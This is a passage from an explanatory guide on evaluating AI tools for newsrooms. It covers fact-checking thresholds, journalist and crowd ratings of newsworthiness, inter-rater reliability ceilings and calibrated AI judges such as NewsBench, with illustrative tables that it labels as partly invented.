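Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 new claims over six days using the evidence available at the time. At a threshold of 75%, RealTiCheck's precision on supported claims was 0.88, meaning the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its "supported" labels. At 25%, its F1 for supported claims was 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 was 0.87, but these are the easier claims, and a newsroom can't identify them in advance.

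The table shows how moving the threshold changes the results. It uses invented numbers for 100 claims, 60 of them true, chosen to match the study's precision at 75% and its F1 at 25%.

| | 75% threshold | 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims labelled supported | 42 | 72 |
| True claims among them | 37 | 55 |
| False claims among them | 5 | 17 |
| True claims left unlabelled | 23 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.76 |
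| Recall | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Suppose the newsroom removes claims labeled as supported from its list and checks the rest. Raising the threshold from 25% to 75% keeps 12 more false claims on the list, but it also leaves 18 more true claims for people to check.

Arya and colleagues suggest favouring precision in routine work and recall during high-stakes events. A buyer should ask which claims the recall refers to. Their published figures are for supported claims, so high recall means confirming as many true statements as possible, which would suit a newsroom sorting reports after an earthquake. A team looking for falsehoods needs the setting that favours precision. In the example, the 75% threshold keeps 35 of the 40 false claims on the list, compared with 23 at the 25% threshold.

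"Not supported" is also a mixed category, since it can cover both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that nobody has written about yet. A fact-checker has to treat these very differently, and the second kind is likely to be common among claims only a few hours old.

### What 103 journalists thought

Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 journalists to rate their system through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Of these journalists, 93% had fact-checking experience. They read an explanation of the process with a worked example, then rated what the system had produced for five claims: the questions and the reasons for asking them, a selection of the answers, and the final summary with its verdict. The journalists did not run the system on claims of their own.

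The journalists' average scores ranged from 3.39 to 3.86 out of 5. They gave the questions the highest score. The lowest was for how well the facts in the machine's summaries matched those in professional fact-checkers' summaries, and only 67% of ratings found the two factually aligned. Yet 81% of ratings judged the machine's summary at least as credible and rigorous as the professional one. Some journalists must therefore have found a summary credible even though they thought its facts differed from the professional version. The study didn't establish which version was right in those cases, so it is better evidence that the explanations are convincing than that they are correct.

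The journalists' written comments were mostly about sources. They wanted clear criteria for how the system selects sources and assesses their bias. 38% rated its selection and validation of sources highly or exceptionally transparent, and 45% rated it adequate. Altoe and colleagues conclude from this that such systems should assist journalists rather than replace them. They also cite earlier research in which journalists welcomed automated fact-checking as long as they kept their autonomy and authority over the work.

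The worry about sources is justified. The blogger aphyr, in *The future of fact checking is lies, I guess*, describes an AI fact-checking site that denied that a federal agent had shot a Chicago pastor in the head with a pepper ball during a protest, even though Fox News had reported the shooting, there was video of it, and a government official had posted about it. The site's articles cited many sources and included a note that their findings were based on the materials supplied. A reader could follow every step of the argument without noticing that the search had missed the story.

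### The case that manual fact-checking is over

Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, reports in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) that he tuned a new AI agent on about two hundred examples and then left it to check 82 photos from X overnight. One photo showed two children in a shop holding copies of the video game San Andreas, and the post said they were the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez in 2004. The agent found an interview suggesting that the two had met around 2009. It also spotted Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children, although the Xbox edition didn't reach North American shops until June 2005. It traced another picture, of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, to a press photograph from a film set in which he wore different clothes.

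Caulfield calls the results far beyond what one person in a thousand could do. He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches. He expects fact-checkers to thrive, and says the agent's output still "requires human validation".

He judged the checks himself, chose which ones to show, and did not say how many of the 82 were right, so his evidence is a demonstration that does not measure the agent's accuracy. He notes that many of the checks drew on older fact-checks, and that some of the photos had been debunked ten years earlier. He regards this as normal, since much human fact-checking does the same. But it means the agent benefits from work that fewer organisations are doing than in 2024.

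Caulfield has a fair point about the standard of comparison, though. His earlier post, *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, defends a sentence in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, that PolitiFact had listed as misleading. The sentence said that physics is traditionally the first Nobel Prize presented at the ceremony, and Caulfield argues that this was not a hallucination. If he is right, the human fact-checkers were mistaken, and a test that treats their verdicts as the truth would have wrongly counted the sentence as an AI error.

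Fact-checkers had largely stated their position before Caulfield's post appeared on November 23, including Full Fact, which had a rule against asking models for verdicts. The European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-Checking* (2026), an account of a panel of researchers, reports that fact-checkers use AI to work faster but not to automate journalistic decisions, and that human control is central to their professional identity. Professional identity is a weaker argument for human control than accuracy. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) discuss users' notes on social media, which are also moving towards AI. They point out that fact-checkers know misinformation well enough to judge a rival system, but also have their own authority and future relevance at stake.

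The two sides disagree less than Caulfield's title suggests, because both want a person to review the machine's verdict before it reaches the public. They differ over how much of the research that person should do, but that difference is shrinking. MBZUAI's *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles* describes AI agents that draft whole articles, and David Corney, who wrote about Full Fact's claim matching, is one of the researchers who developed them.

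### Which reasons for ranking remain

Full Fact's software picks up roughly 240,000 items a day. Checking all of them at 15 minutes each would keep about 2,500 laptops busy around the clock and, at up to 100 web pages per claim, would mean fetching up to 24 million pages a day. Faster hardware would reduce the number of machines, but a charity still couldn't afford to check everything. Filtering leaves several dozen claims, and one laptop could check 50 in twelve and a half hours. Automatic checking therefore removes the need to choose among the last few dozen claims, which takes up editorial meetings, but newsrooms would still need the filter that removes the first 99%.

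An editor has to approve each check, and doing so properly takes longer than reading it. For the San Andreas photo, an editor would have to open the interview and the release announcement, then look at the boxes on the shelf. At ten minutes a check, 82 checks would take nearly 14 hours. An editor who skips this work is relying on the machine. Claims that were waiting for research therefore become drafts waiting for approval, and a newsroom with more drafts than it can approve has to decide which to read first.

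An AI agent can only search for what somebody has published. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a bot that drafts Community Notes about election rumours on X. State and local government websites and social platforms often block automated access. When an election official explains an incident on Facebook, the bot usually has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats the explanation elsewhere. Some rumours also turn out to be true, and at first only people with knowledge of the incident can say which. In the prostate screening case, the fact-checker settled the claim by contacting the study's author. Ranking matters more for claims like these because people have to research them, and few people are available to do it. DiResta's bot also uses a model for triage before it drafts anything, and DiResta approves each note before submitting it.

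Few people would read 300 fact-checks a day from one newsroom, but readers' attention is less of a limit when the check appears with the claim, as a label on a post or a chatbot's answer to someone who asked. Andy Dudfield, who leads Full Fact's AI work, told a panel covered by the International Fact-Checking Network that fact-checkers should ask where their checks need to exist, now that millions of people turn to chatbots for answers. Nobody needs to rank a claim that a reader has already chosen to ask about, though readers who believe a claim and never ask still depend on someone else to choose it for checking.

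A correct check may also never be shown. X shows a Community Note only if raters with differing views agree that it is helpful. When influencers alleged that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election, both people and AI bots submitted notes, but DiResta reports that none passed, so producing more would not have helped.

An editor can't tell from a verdict whether anyone needs it. The check on John Cena's dress, for example, may be flawless but not worth publishing. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content is now nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, and treats how much of it causes harm as a separate question. AI makes both fakes and checks easier to produce, so the number of false items that nobody needs to hear about will probably grow.

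Publishing a check can spread the claim, even if the check took little work, while a check that stays private doesn't. In October 2025, a proposed Community Note wrongly stated that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never approved the note, and only some users could see it. But CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots spread and that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted. Newsrooms should therefore keep automatic verdicts internal until an editor has approved them.

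Private checks could improve ranking if newsrooms ran them first. The first question in Cunliffe-Jones's model for judging harm is whether a claim would substantively mislead people who believe it, which is hard to answer before a fact-check. A provisional verdict gives a rough answer within minutes, so the team can rank claims by likely harm with less guesswork. The team should use the verdict to order the list but not to delete claims from it. In the RealTiCheck example, deleting every claim rated as supported would remove five of the 40 false ones even at the strict threshold, and no editor would see them.

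## Testing the output with journalists

Front pages and old fact-checks record what journalists chose before a tool existed. To learn what journalists think of the tool's choices, developers have to ask them, and what they can conclude from the answers depends on how they ask.

### Output quality, newsworthiness and usefulness

Suppose a tool gives a reporter this lead: "The council paid £400,000 to settle a claim about a care home." The output quality is good if the documents support the sum, the reason and the parties. The lead is newsworthy if readers ought to hear about it. The tool is useful if it brings the reporter a story sooner, or one they would have missed. A lead can be accurate but not newsworthy, or accurate and newsworthy but not useful, for example because the reporter published the story last week.

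Developers often test one quality of a tool and let buyers assume the others. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) is more careful. It tests small language models that search investigative documents on a single workstation, so that sensitive files need not go to a commercial AI service. It measures whether the answers are accurate and the citations valid, and leaves newsworthiness to future work. From good results on such a test, an editor could conclude that the system reads documents well, but not that it finds newsworthy stories.

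Nishal, Li and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism*, proposed testing newsroom AI on the quality of its output, the quality of people's interaction with it, and its fit with professional ethics. They suggest judging output by news values such as surprise and timeliness as well as by general measures such as fluency. They also note that the acceptable error rate depends on the user. A reporter looking for ideas can tolerate mistakes that would be serious for a reader who sees only the finished article.

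Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, brought 23 journalism practitioners together for a day to design tests of generative AI. Small groups worked on six uses of AI, including summarising, searching documents and fact-checking, and on six values, including accuracy, transparency and timeliness. The participants found it hard to turn a task into something measurable and to match the measures to their values. In response, the researchers wrote a "cookbook" that newsrooms can adapt, and built a first version for extracting information from documents. Choosing which stories to pursue was not among the six uses, so a newsroom buying a triage tool can use the cookbook to help design a test of newsworthiness but won't find one ready-made.

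### Four kinds of test

The table lists the kinds of test from the least to the most realistic.

| Test | What journalists do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating single items | Score each item on its own, often from 1 to 5 | Whether the tool's scores follow theirs, and on which items they part | Whether they would choose the item over others competing for the same hour |
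| Choosing from a list | Search or read a list and pick a few items | What they give up when they can't have everything | Whether the picks would have become stories |
| Comparing two lists blind | Say which of two unlabelled lists they would rather work from | Which of two methods they prefer when they don't know which is which | Whether either list is good enough to use |
| Using the tool at work | Use it on live material, with their usual deadlines | Whether it leads to stories and whether staff keep opening it | What they would have found without it, unless some staff or some days go without |

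The more realistic a test is, the harder its results are to interpret. In a controlled test, ten journalists can rate the same 50 items, and the developer can compare their ratings with each other and with the tool's. In a working newsroom, the material changes every day and no two people look at the same items, so good results one week may be due to the tool or to that week's news.

### Rating single items

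In 2025, researchers at Northwestern University tested a prompt for judging newsworthiness, described in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*. They based it on four news values: timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience. Three of the researchers read 20 trade-press articles on the use of generative AI in newsrooms, a subject they know well. They marked 75 separate uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness. Five OpenAI models, all since replaced by newer ones, then did the same.

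| Model | F1 for finding items | Correlation with average human score | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 44% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.46 | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 16% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.23 | 14% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 37% | 80% |

The F1 of 0.94 means that o3 listed nearly the same uses of AI as the researchers, whether or not those uses were interesting. The 20 articles came from the collection that the researchers used to revise the prompt, so the F1 may be lower on new articles. GPT-5, the newest of the five models, did worst because it listed 24 items that the researchers had not marked.

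The last column makes the newsworthiness scores look better than they were. The study also reports R², which compares a model's errors with those from giving every item the average human score. R² was negative for all five models, which means the average would have come closer. The error figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.67. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 86% of them would lie within one point of their average, so a tool that gave every item the average score would match o3 on this measure. However, the correlations show that o3 could rank items to some extent, which such a tool could not do.

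The human ratings that the models were meant to match were also inconsistent. Cohen's kappa between the raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.29. Basic kappa is strict on a five-point scale, because it counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement. Even so, the raters were colleagues who had worked on the same prompt for the same beat, and some of them agreed hardly more often than chance would predict.

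### How disagreement caps a tool's score

Disagreement between raters limits the score that even an ideal tool could reach, and for ratings the limit can be calculated. Think of each journalist's rating as a judgement that journalists share plus a personal part, which includes taste, mood and slips. If two journalists' ratings correlate at 0.30, the shared judgement accounts for 30% of the variance (a measure of spread) in each one's ratings, and the personal part for the other 70%. Now average the two:

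1. The shared part stays the same, at 0.30.
2. The personal parts differ and partly cancel out, which halves their variance from 0.70 to 0.35.
3. The reliability of the average, meaning the proportion of its variance that is shared, is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35), or about 0.46.
4. A tool that predicted the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with the average at the square root of 0.46, or about 0.68.

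For k raters whose scores correlate at r, the reliability of the average is k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). With r at 0.30, adding raters raises the ceiling:

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest correlation for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In the Northwestern study, o3's correlation with the average of three raters was 0.52, but the maximum possible was below 1.00 because the raters disagreed. If the raters' scores correlated at 0.30, the maximum was 0.75. If they correlated at 0.15, it was 0.59, and o3 was close to it. The study reports kappas for its raters but not correlations, so the exact maximum is unknown.

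A developer can raise a tool's score just by hiring more raters, so scores from different panels aren't comparable. A tool can also agree with a panel much more closely than with any one member. In Mel and Noir's study, European editors judging whether articles were forward-looking had a reliability of 0.747 as a group and perhaps 0.13 individually. A perfect predictor of their shared judgement would correlate at 0.86 with the panel but at only 0.36 with one editor, so an editor who tried it could reasonably conclude that it didn't work.

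A tool can exceed the ceiling if it also learns personal preferences, for example by training on the same people's past choices. Copying their habits may suit a desk of two editors but won't transfer to another newsroom.

The calculation also treats disagreement as noise, though some of it is reasonable. A reporter for a general newspaper and one for a science magazine may give the same item a 2 and a 5 and both be right about their readers, so the average of 3.5 helps neither. One person's judgement can also change. A fact-checker interviewed for *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* put potential harm first at the height of the pandemic, but later gave more weight to topic and public interest when checking claims about Israel and Gaza.

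### Choosing from a list

People can rate everything as important, but the experiment in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* made 16 professional fact-checkers choose. Fourteen were full-time journalists and two were researchers who had worked as fact-checkers. They came from the United States, Britain, Australia, South Africa, India and Nepal, and each took part in a video session of about 90 minutes.

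The fact-checkers all used two versions of the prototype, half in one order and half in the other. One version ranked tweets about COVID-19 by a single check-worthiness score. The other replaced that score with the prototype's four sliders, one for each built-in factor. Both had a search box and let users write their own filter. The fact-checkers collected as many interesting tweets as they could, wrote a filter, searched again, and then picked the three tweets they would recommend to an editor. Each version had different tweets, so nobody saw the same one twice, but one set may have been better than the other.

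The next table compares what the fact-checkers said about the four factors with how they used the sliders. A difference counts as significant here if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

| | Checkable | Likely false | Likely harmful | Of public interest | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, rated 1 to 5 | 4.44 | 4.63 | 4.81 | 4.50 | No |
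| Ease of finding such claims, rated 1 to 5 | 4.13 | 3.69 | 4.31 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Slider weight when choosing a claim, 0 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.45 | No |
| Slider weight over the whole task, 0 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Times the user moved the slider | 2.69 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 2.13 | No |

The fact-checkers rated harm most important but gave checkability the highest weight when they chose. Neither difference was significant, so these results don't establish a mismatch between their ratings and their choices. The importance ratings were so close to 5 that they hardly separated the factors. The firmest result is that, over the whole task, the fact-checkers gave public interest significantly less weight than each of the other three factors, although they rated its importance at 4.50.

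This may reflect the material more than their values. The label for public interest covers topics such as healthcare, and every tweet was about COVID-19, so the slider could do little to separate them. Whether users turn up a slider depends on how well it filters the items in front of them as well as on how much they care about the factor.

Most of the fact-checkers did not weigh the four factors all at once. The researchers compared each person's slider movements with their comments and identified three levels: prerequisites, factors that mattered depending on the case, and factors that came into play only occasionally. Eight of the 16 fact-checkers showed all three levels, six showed two, and two showed no order.

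Six fact-checkers said they looked first for checkable claims, which one called "non-negotiable". They then considered harm and public interest together, partly because checking a harmful claim that few people care about might spread it. Only a few then looked for claims likely to be false, and they did so because their organisations had partnerships with social media platforms that wanted false claims dealt with. Claims that somebody was simply curious about, including some that looked true, had the lowest priority.

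All three participants from India started with harm instead. One said that when an opinion is dangerous enough, the team responds with other relevant opinions, even though the original can't be fact-checked. Another began with public interest and harm at or near their maximum weights, and raised the weight of checkability only before the last choice. A tool that drops every uncheckable claim would suit the first group but not this one, so the checkability requirement should be a setting. However, the researchers sorted the factors into levels by hand, and three people are too few to establish a national difference.

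In the first search, people picked about as many tweets with the sliders (5.44 each) as with the single score (5.25), but their picks overlapped more. The 87 picks made with the sliders covered only 43 different tweets, while the 84 made with the single score covered 63. The sliders may have led everyone to the most deserving claims. They may also have shown everyone the same tweets, since one user noticed that some claims stayed at the top whichever factor he favoured. Competing fact-checking teams that used such a tool could end up checking the same claims.

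On average, 2.06 of each person's three final picks came from the first search with the sliders, compared with 1.44 from the first search with the single score. The difference was barely statistically significant. No outside editor judged the picks, so the result doesn't show that the sliders led people to better claims.

After each version, the fact-checkers rated ten statements about their experience from 1 to 5, and the sliders scored significantly higher on five:

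| The tool helped me to | Single score | Four sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the scope of a topic | 3.69 | 4.44 |
| Search for a specific topic | 3.44 | 4.56 |
| Look up many relevant claims | 3.44 | 4.25 |
| Investigate several aspects of check-worthiness | 3.38 | 4.62 |
| Apply several criteria | 3.31 | 4.75 |

The last two almost follow from the design, because the other version had only one score to adjust. Differences were smaller and not significant for the statements closest to an editor's concerns: satisfaction with the claims found (3.75 and 4.19), picking the best ones (3.56 and 4.12) and discovering unexpected ones (3.75 and 4.06). Two fact-checkers also valued the sliders for showing why a claim ranked high, which the tools they use every day don't do.

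When participants wrote their own filters, those who knew a subject well made them narrow. One filter looked for claims that mentioned the American reporting system for vaccine side effects along with deaths and bad reactions linked to the vaccines. Other participants wrote broad filters, such as one named "chaos" for content meant to cause chaos, or one for extreme claims likely to spread by creating fear. Broad filters seemed most helpful at the start of a news event, when nobody knows yet which claims to look for. Nobody wrote a filter for claims that had already been checked, were hard to verify, or might spread further if checked.

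With the sliders, users who added their own filter made significantly fewer searches (0.50 on average, down from 2.56). They always wrote the filter after a first round of searching, though, so they may have needed fewer searches because they already knew the material. The filters did not significantly change how many claims people picked or how many of those became finalists. Several people struggled to word their filters, and one said, "I don't know how to correctly word my idea in the prompt." The filters ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an outdated model. A current model might interpret the same words better, but it still could not supply a criterion that the user had failed to express.

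### Comparing two lists blind

The 16 fact-checkers could see which version they were using, and people often prefer the one with more controls. A blind comparison removes that influence. The developer draws two lists of equal length from the same stories, removes names and scores, shuffles which list comes first, and asks journalists which they would rather work from. Using the same stories controls for the day's news, and asking for a preference avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently.

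The result depends on what the tool's list is compared with. Journalists preferred a model's list of San Francisco proposals 84% of the time, but the alternative was a random list. A more informative comparison is with whatever the newsroom uses now, such as a keyword alert or a reporter's own morning selection. Even then, the comparison shows only which list is better, and journalists can't tell from reading the two lists whether both missed the week's most important story.

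Reducing a list to only its items also removes things that may make the tool useful, such as a reason for each choice or a link to the source. A blind test is therefore a good way to choose between ranking methods, but it is poor evidence of whether a newsroom needs the tool.

### Using the tool at work

The Northwestern researchers followed their rating test with a one-week field test. Each day the system collected articles about AI and journalism from Google Alerts, and o3 extracted and scored the items in them. A run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents. Over the week the system processed 89 articles and produced 274 items. A reporter who covers the subject then reviewed a random sample of 20.

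The reporter and the model had similar average scores, 3.47 and 3.27, but they gave the same score to only 27% of items and came within one point on 47%. In the earlier rating test, o3 had come within one point on 86%. When the researchers treated a score of 4 or more as a recommendation, precision and recall were both 0.50. Three of the items that both the reporter and the model scored 4 or more were new to the reporter.

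These numbers rest on very few judgements. The percentages for matching scores fit 4 and 7 items out of 15, so the reporter probably didn't score all 20. With 15 items, one changed score would move exact agreement by almost seven percentage points. The recall of 0.50 covers only items the system had extracted, so a story that Google Alerts missed could not lower it.

The reporter was one of the study's authors. Someone who helped build a system knows what it looks for, may read a vague summary generously, and has an interest in the result. The unflattering scores suggest that this didn't distort the outcome much, but an independent reporter's judgement would be better evidence, particularly on whether the three new leads were worth having.

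The three leads are the most encouraging result because they concern usefulness, which the rating test could not measure. The leads described specific tools or policies and their effect on a newsroom. Even good items were only starting points, since the reporter still needed concrete cases, technical details, costs, the scale of use, and the names of people to call. Four of the 20 items were duplicates because the system processed each article separately and could not detect when two covered the same thing. The study doesn't report whether any lead became a published story.

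### What makes a tool useful to a reporter

Nishal, Sinchai and Diakopoulos (2023), in *Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools*, interviewed 11 science journalists while they tried a prototype. It ranked new computer-science papers by a newsworthiness score from 0 to 100 and by similarity to an outlet's past coverage, and it used GPT-3 to suggest story angles. The journalists imagined they were looking for leads, so the sessions were more realistic than choosing from a list but less realistic than using a tool at work.

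In a small earlier check against two experienced science reporters, eight of the ten papers that the newsworthiness score ranked highest were newsworthy. The interviews show why a good precision at 10 doesn't settle whether people will use the tool:

- Three reporters with more than ten years' experience paid little attention to the score, because they trusted their own sense of what would sell. Two newer freelancers, whose pitches editors had recently rejected as too niche, found the scores educational.
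- Reporters for general news outlets wanted the newest papers, and one said that research published a few days ago was "already old news". A reporter who wrote for science-focused outlets would have gone back two years for an important finding.
- Two journalists deliberately looked for papers with middling scores, hoping to find good stories that others had missed. One of them worried that 20 or 30 rivals with the same tool would all see the same leads.
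- Looking at the bottom of the list made one reporter trust the top more, because the low-ranked papers really were technical details that no reader would want.

One journalist would check such a tool every week if it produced two stories a year. If it showed ten papers a week, that would be 2 successes in 520, a precision of 0.4%, and the tool would fail any standard test. The journalist could accept this because checking took little time and a single good story was very valuable. But a reporter with an hour before an editorial meeting would waste that hour on one irrelevant list. Usefulness therefore depends on how much misses and false alarms matter to the particular user, which neither ratings nor F1 scores measure.

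### AI judges calibrated to experts

Journalists' time is expensive, and a developer who changes a prompt every week can't convene a panel each time. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse expert judgement when testing how well chatbots answer questions about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals first explained how they assess information, and the researchers turned their explanations into written standards. Other specialists applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then revised the instructions for AI judges until the judges' verdicts came close to the experts', and tested the judges on held-out examples.

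The table gives the results on those examples. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The F1 here is macro-F1.

| What the judges decided | Agreement among experts (alpha) | AI judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types a source belongs to | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.39 | 0.69 |
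| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Which way a biased answer leans | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The judge did worst on whether evidence supports a claim, where the experts also agreed least, as expected if expert agreement limits how well a judge can score. Most of the experts' disagreements there were about how strictly to apply the standard, such as whether "most states" had really said something. State control is an exception, since the judge almost always matched the final label although the experts agreed only moderately, probably because their disagreements were slips that the senior expert could correct. Settling disagreements raises the limit when one side is mistaken, but when both sides have a case, it replaces a divided panel with one person's preference.

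Calibration shows that an AI judge applies a particular set of rules much as particular experts do, on material like the test examples. The judge can then score thousands of items and repeat the test after every change to a tool. But calibration can't show that the rules are right. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree with their rules on neutrality, and their full decision procedure is proprietary, so an editor can't check it line by line.

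The experts can also be wrong. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous or flawed. The F1 of 0.69 therefore understates the judge's accuracy in some cases, and a judge trained to imitate the experts more closely would also copy their oversights.

Small errors add up when a score combines many verdicts. NewsBench passes an answer on factual accuracy only if the judge finds no false claim in it, and the four chatbots it tested averaged between 11 and 19 claims per answer. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, an answer with 11 true claims would fail 20% of the time and one with 19 would fail 32% of the time, so a chatbot that made more claims would look less accurate. The factual judge also runs on OpenAI models, and OpenAI's chatbot came first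 on factual accuracy, with 91% of its answers passing. That ranking may be right, but a buyer should ask how well the judge matched the experts on each developer's answers.

NewsBench doesn't measure newsworthiness, and its method would be harder to apply to that. When the researchers refined their rules on types of source, agreement among the experts (alpha) rose from 0.74 to 0.82, because "scholarly" and "commercial" can be defined. The Northwestern raters had worked on written news values together, and their agreement (kappa) was still below 0.30. A developer could use an AI judge calibrated to their average to check cheaply whether a new version of a tool had drifted from it. But the judge wouldn't help an editor decide whether the average was worth following, and it would need new ratings whenever events changed what the journalists cared about.

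## Testing the output with lay people, and how they differ from journalists

Developers often ask lay raters instead of journalists to judge a tool's output. Lay raters are cheap, and developers can recruit hundreds of them through websites for paid online tasks. They also represent the audience. Developers need to decide which of these reasons applies before they design a test, because disagreements with journalists count as errors if lay raters are replacing journalists, but are what the developer wants to learn about if the raters represent readers.

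### Interesting, important or well made

A developer can ask raters whether an item is interesting, important, or well made, and the same item often gets different answers to these questions. A change to the rules on pension contributions may bore most readers, affect millions of them, and come with a clear and accurate summary. Lay raters can report whether an item interests them, but to judge its importance they have to predict its effects on other people. Any reader can judge whether a summary is clear, but checking its accuracy requires opening the source.

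Lay raters hardly agree when asked the broad question of whether something belongs in the news. *Modeling Public Perceptions of Science in Media* (2025) describes a large survey in which members of the public rated news articles about science. Their agreement on whether a story should be published in the news was only 0.13 (Krippendorff's alpha). If that figure is treated as the correlation between two raters, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.31, and it takes 15 raters to reach 0.69.

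### Fifty-five papers, two journalists, three workers per paper

The most direct comparison of journalists and lay raters on newsworthiness comes from science news. In *From Crowd Ratings to Predictive Models of Newsworthiness to Support Science Journalism*, Nishal and Diakopoulos (2022) asked whether online workers' ratings could train a tool that finds research worth reporting. They randomly selected 55 computer-science papers posted to a public archive in November 2020, five from each of eleven fields with practical uses.

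Two professional science journalists read each paper's title and abstract and had a link to the full text. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that journalists could find the research interesting enough to report or develop into an article, and explained each rating in two or three sentences.

Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the same material. They were all in the United States and had good records on earlier tasks. Nobody asked them whether a paper would make a story. They answered six narrower questions, also on five-point scales:

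- Is the research relevant to current issues?
- Is it surprising?
- How large could its impact be?
- Would the impact be good or bad, and how strongly?
- Is it controversial?
- Is the abstract easy to understand?

The researchers averaged the three workers' answers to each question and combined the six averages, weighted equally, into one score from 1 to 5.

| | Two journalists | Three workers |
|---|---|---|
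| Average score | 2.74 | 3.18 |
| Standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Papers scoring above 3 | 15 of 55 (27%) | 33 of 55 (60%) |

The workers approved more than twice as many papers as the journalists, but the two groups answered different questions. A journalist's score above 3 means that the paper could make a story, while a worker's combined score can pass 3 because the abstract is clear and the subject topical. A fairer comparison takes the same number of papers from each group. The journalists approved 15 papers, and 8 of these were among the workers' 15 highest-scoring papers, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

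Across all 55 papers, the workers' scores correlated with the journalists' average at 0.38, while the two journalists correlated with each other at only 0.30. The journalists also valued different things. One journalist's scores correlated with the workers' ratings of impact size (0.40), and the other's with their ratings of current relevance (0.41). The workers' ratings of surprise had no significant correlation with either journalist's scores. Leaving out surprise and ease of understanding raised the overall correlation from 0.38 to 0.41.

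The researchers then collected ratings of 500 more papers, using only the four remaining questions. They trained a model to predict whether workers would score a paper above 3, based on its text, its field, how much jargon it used and whether its data or code was public. This model supplied the newsworthiness score in the prototype that Nishal and colleagues later showed to 11 science journalists. The table shows how many papers near the top of each ranking the journalists approved.

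| Papers read from the top | Ranked by the model | Ranked by the workers' own scores | Expected from a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 10 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

The model probably did better than the workers who trained it because three workers' moods and misreadings can distort the score of any one paper, while a model trained on hundreds of papers learns what workers generally like. Its advantage was two papers, though, and had disappeared by the twentieth paper.

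When the model was used as a filter instead of a ranking, it flagged 29 of the 55 papers, including 13 of the 15 that the journalists approved. It flagged every paper that one of the journalists rated above 3, but only 60% of those the other rated above 3.

### What the journalists knew that the workers didn't

The journalists' written reasons explain much of the gap between them and lay readers. Some reasons concerned the research itself, such as how many people it might affect, and a careful lay reader could have given them too. Others depended on knowledge that isn't in the abstract.

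| What the journalists considered | Example from their comments | What a lay rater would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty in the field | Virtual reality for teaching anatomy was nothing unusual | What other researchers have already built |
| Size of the scientific advance | Work by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba was "too incremental" | How far earlier work had got |
| Time until people use it | A system for exploring cities would be more interesting once somebody built it | How long research takes to reach the public |
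| How to tell the story | A survey of recommendation methods was dull but could start a story about algorithms and private data | What editors accept as a story |
| Which publication would take it | A very technical paper might suit Quanta but not Popular Mechanics | What each publication's readers want |

This also explains why surprise failed. Journalists used the word in two senses. One was amazement, which lay people can also feel, as when a journalist imagined software for comparing languages helping to interpret an alien one. The other was departure from what researchers in the field normally do, which only someone who follows the field can notice. A person who has never heard of virtual reality in medical schools will find the anatomy paper surprising, even if such work is common in the field.

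The model's errors showed the same pattern. It missed two papers that the journalists approved based on the stories they could lead to, their likely audience, their scientific importance and how soon people would feel their effects. It also flagged 16 papers that the journalists had turned down, often because the work wasn't new, had no obvious form as a story or suited no publication. Many of these were near misses, with an average journalist score of 2.38. A reporter would probably accept seeing them in a list but object to a tool that presented them as final choices.

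### Whether three workers can replace a journalist

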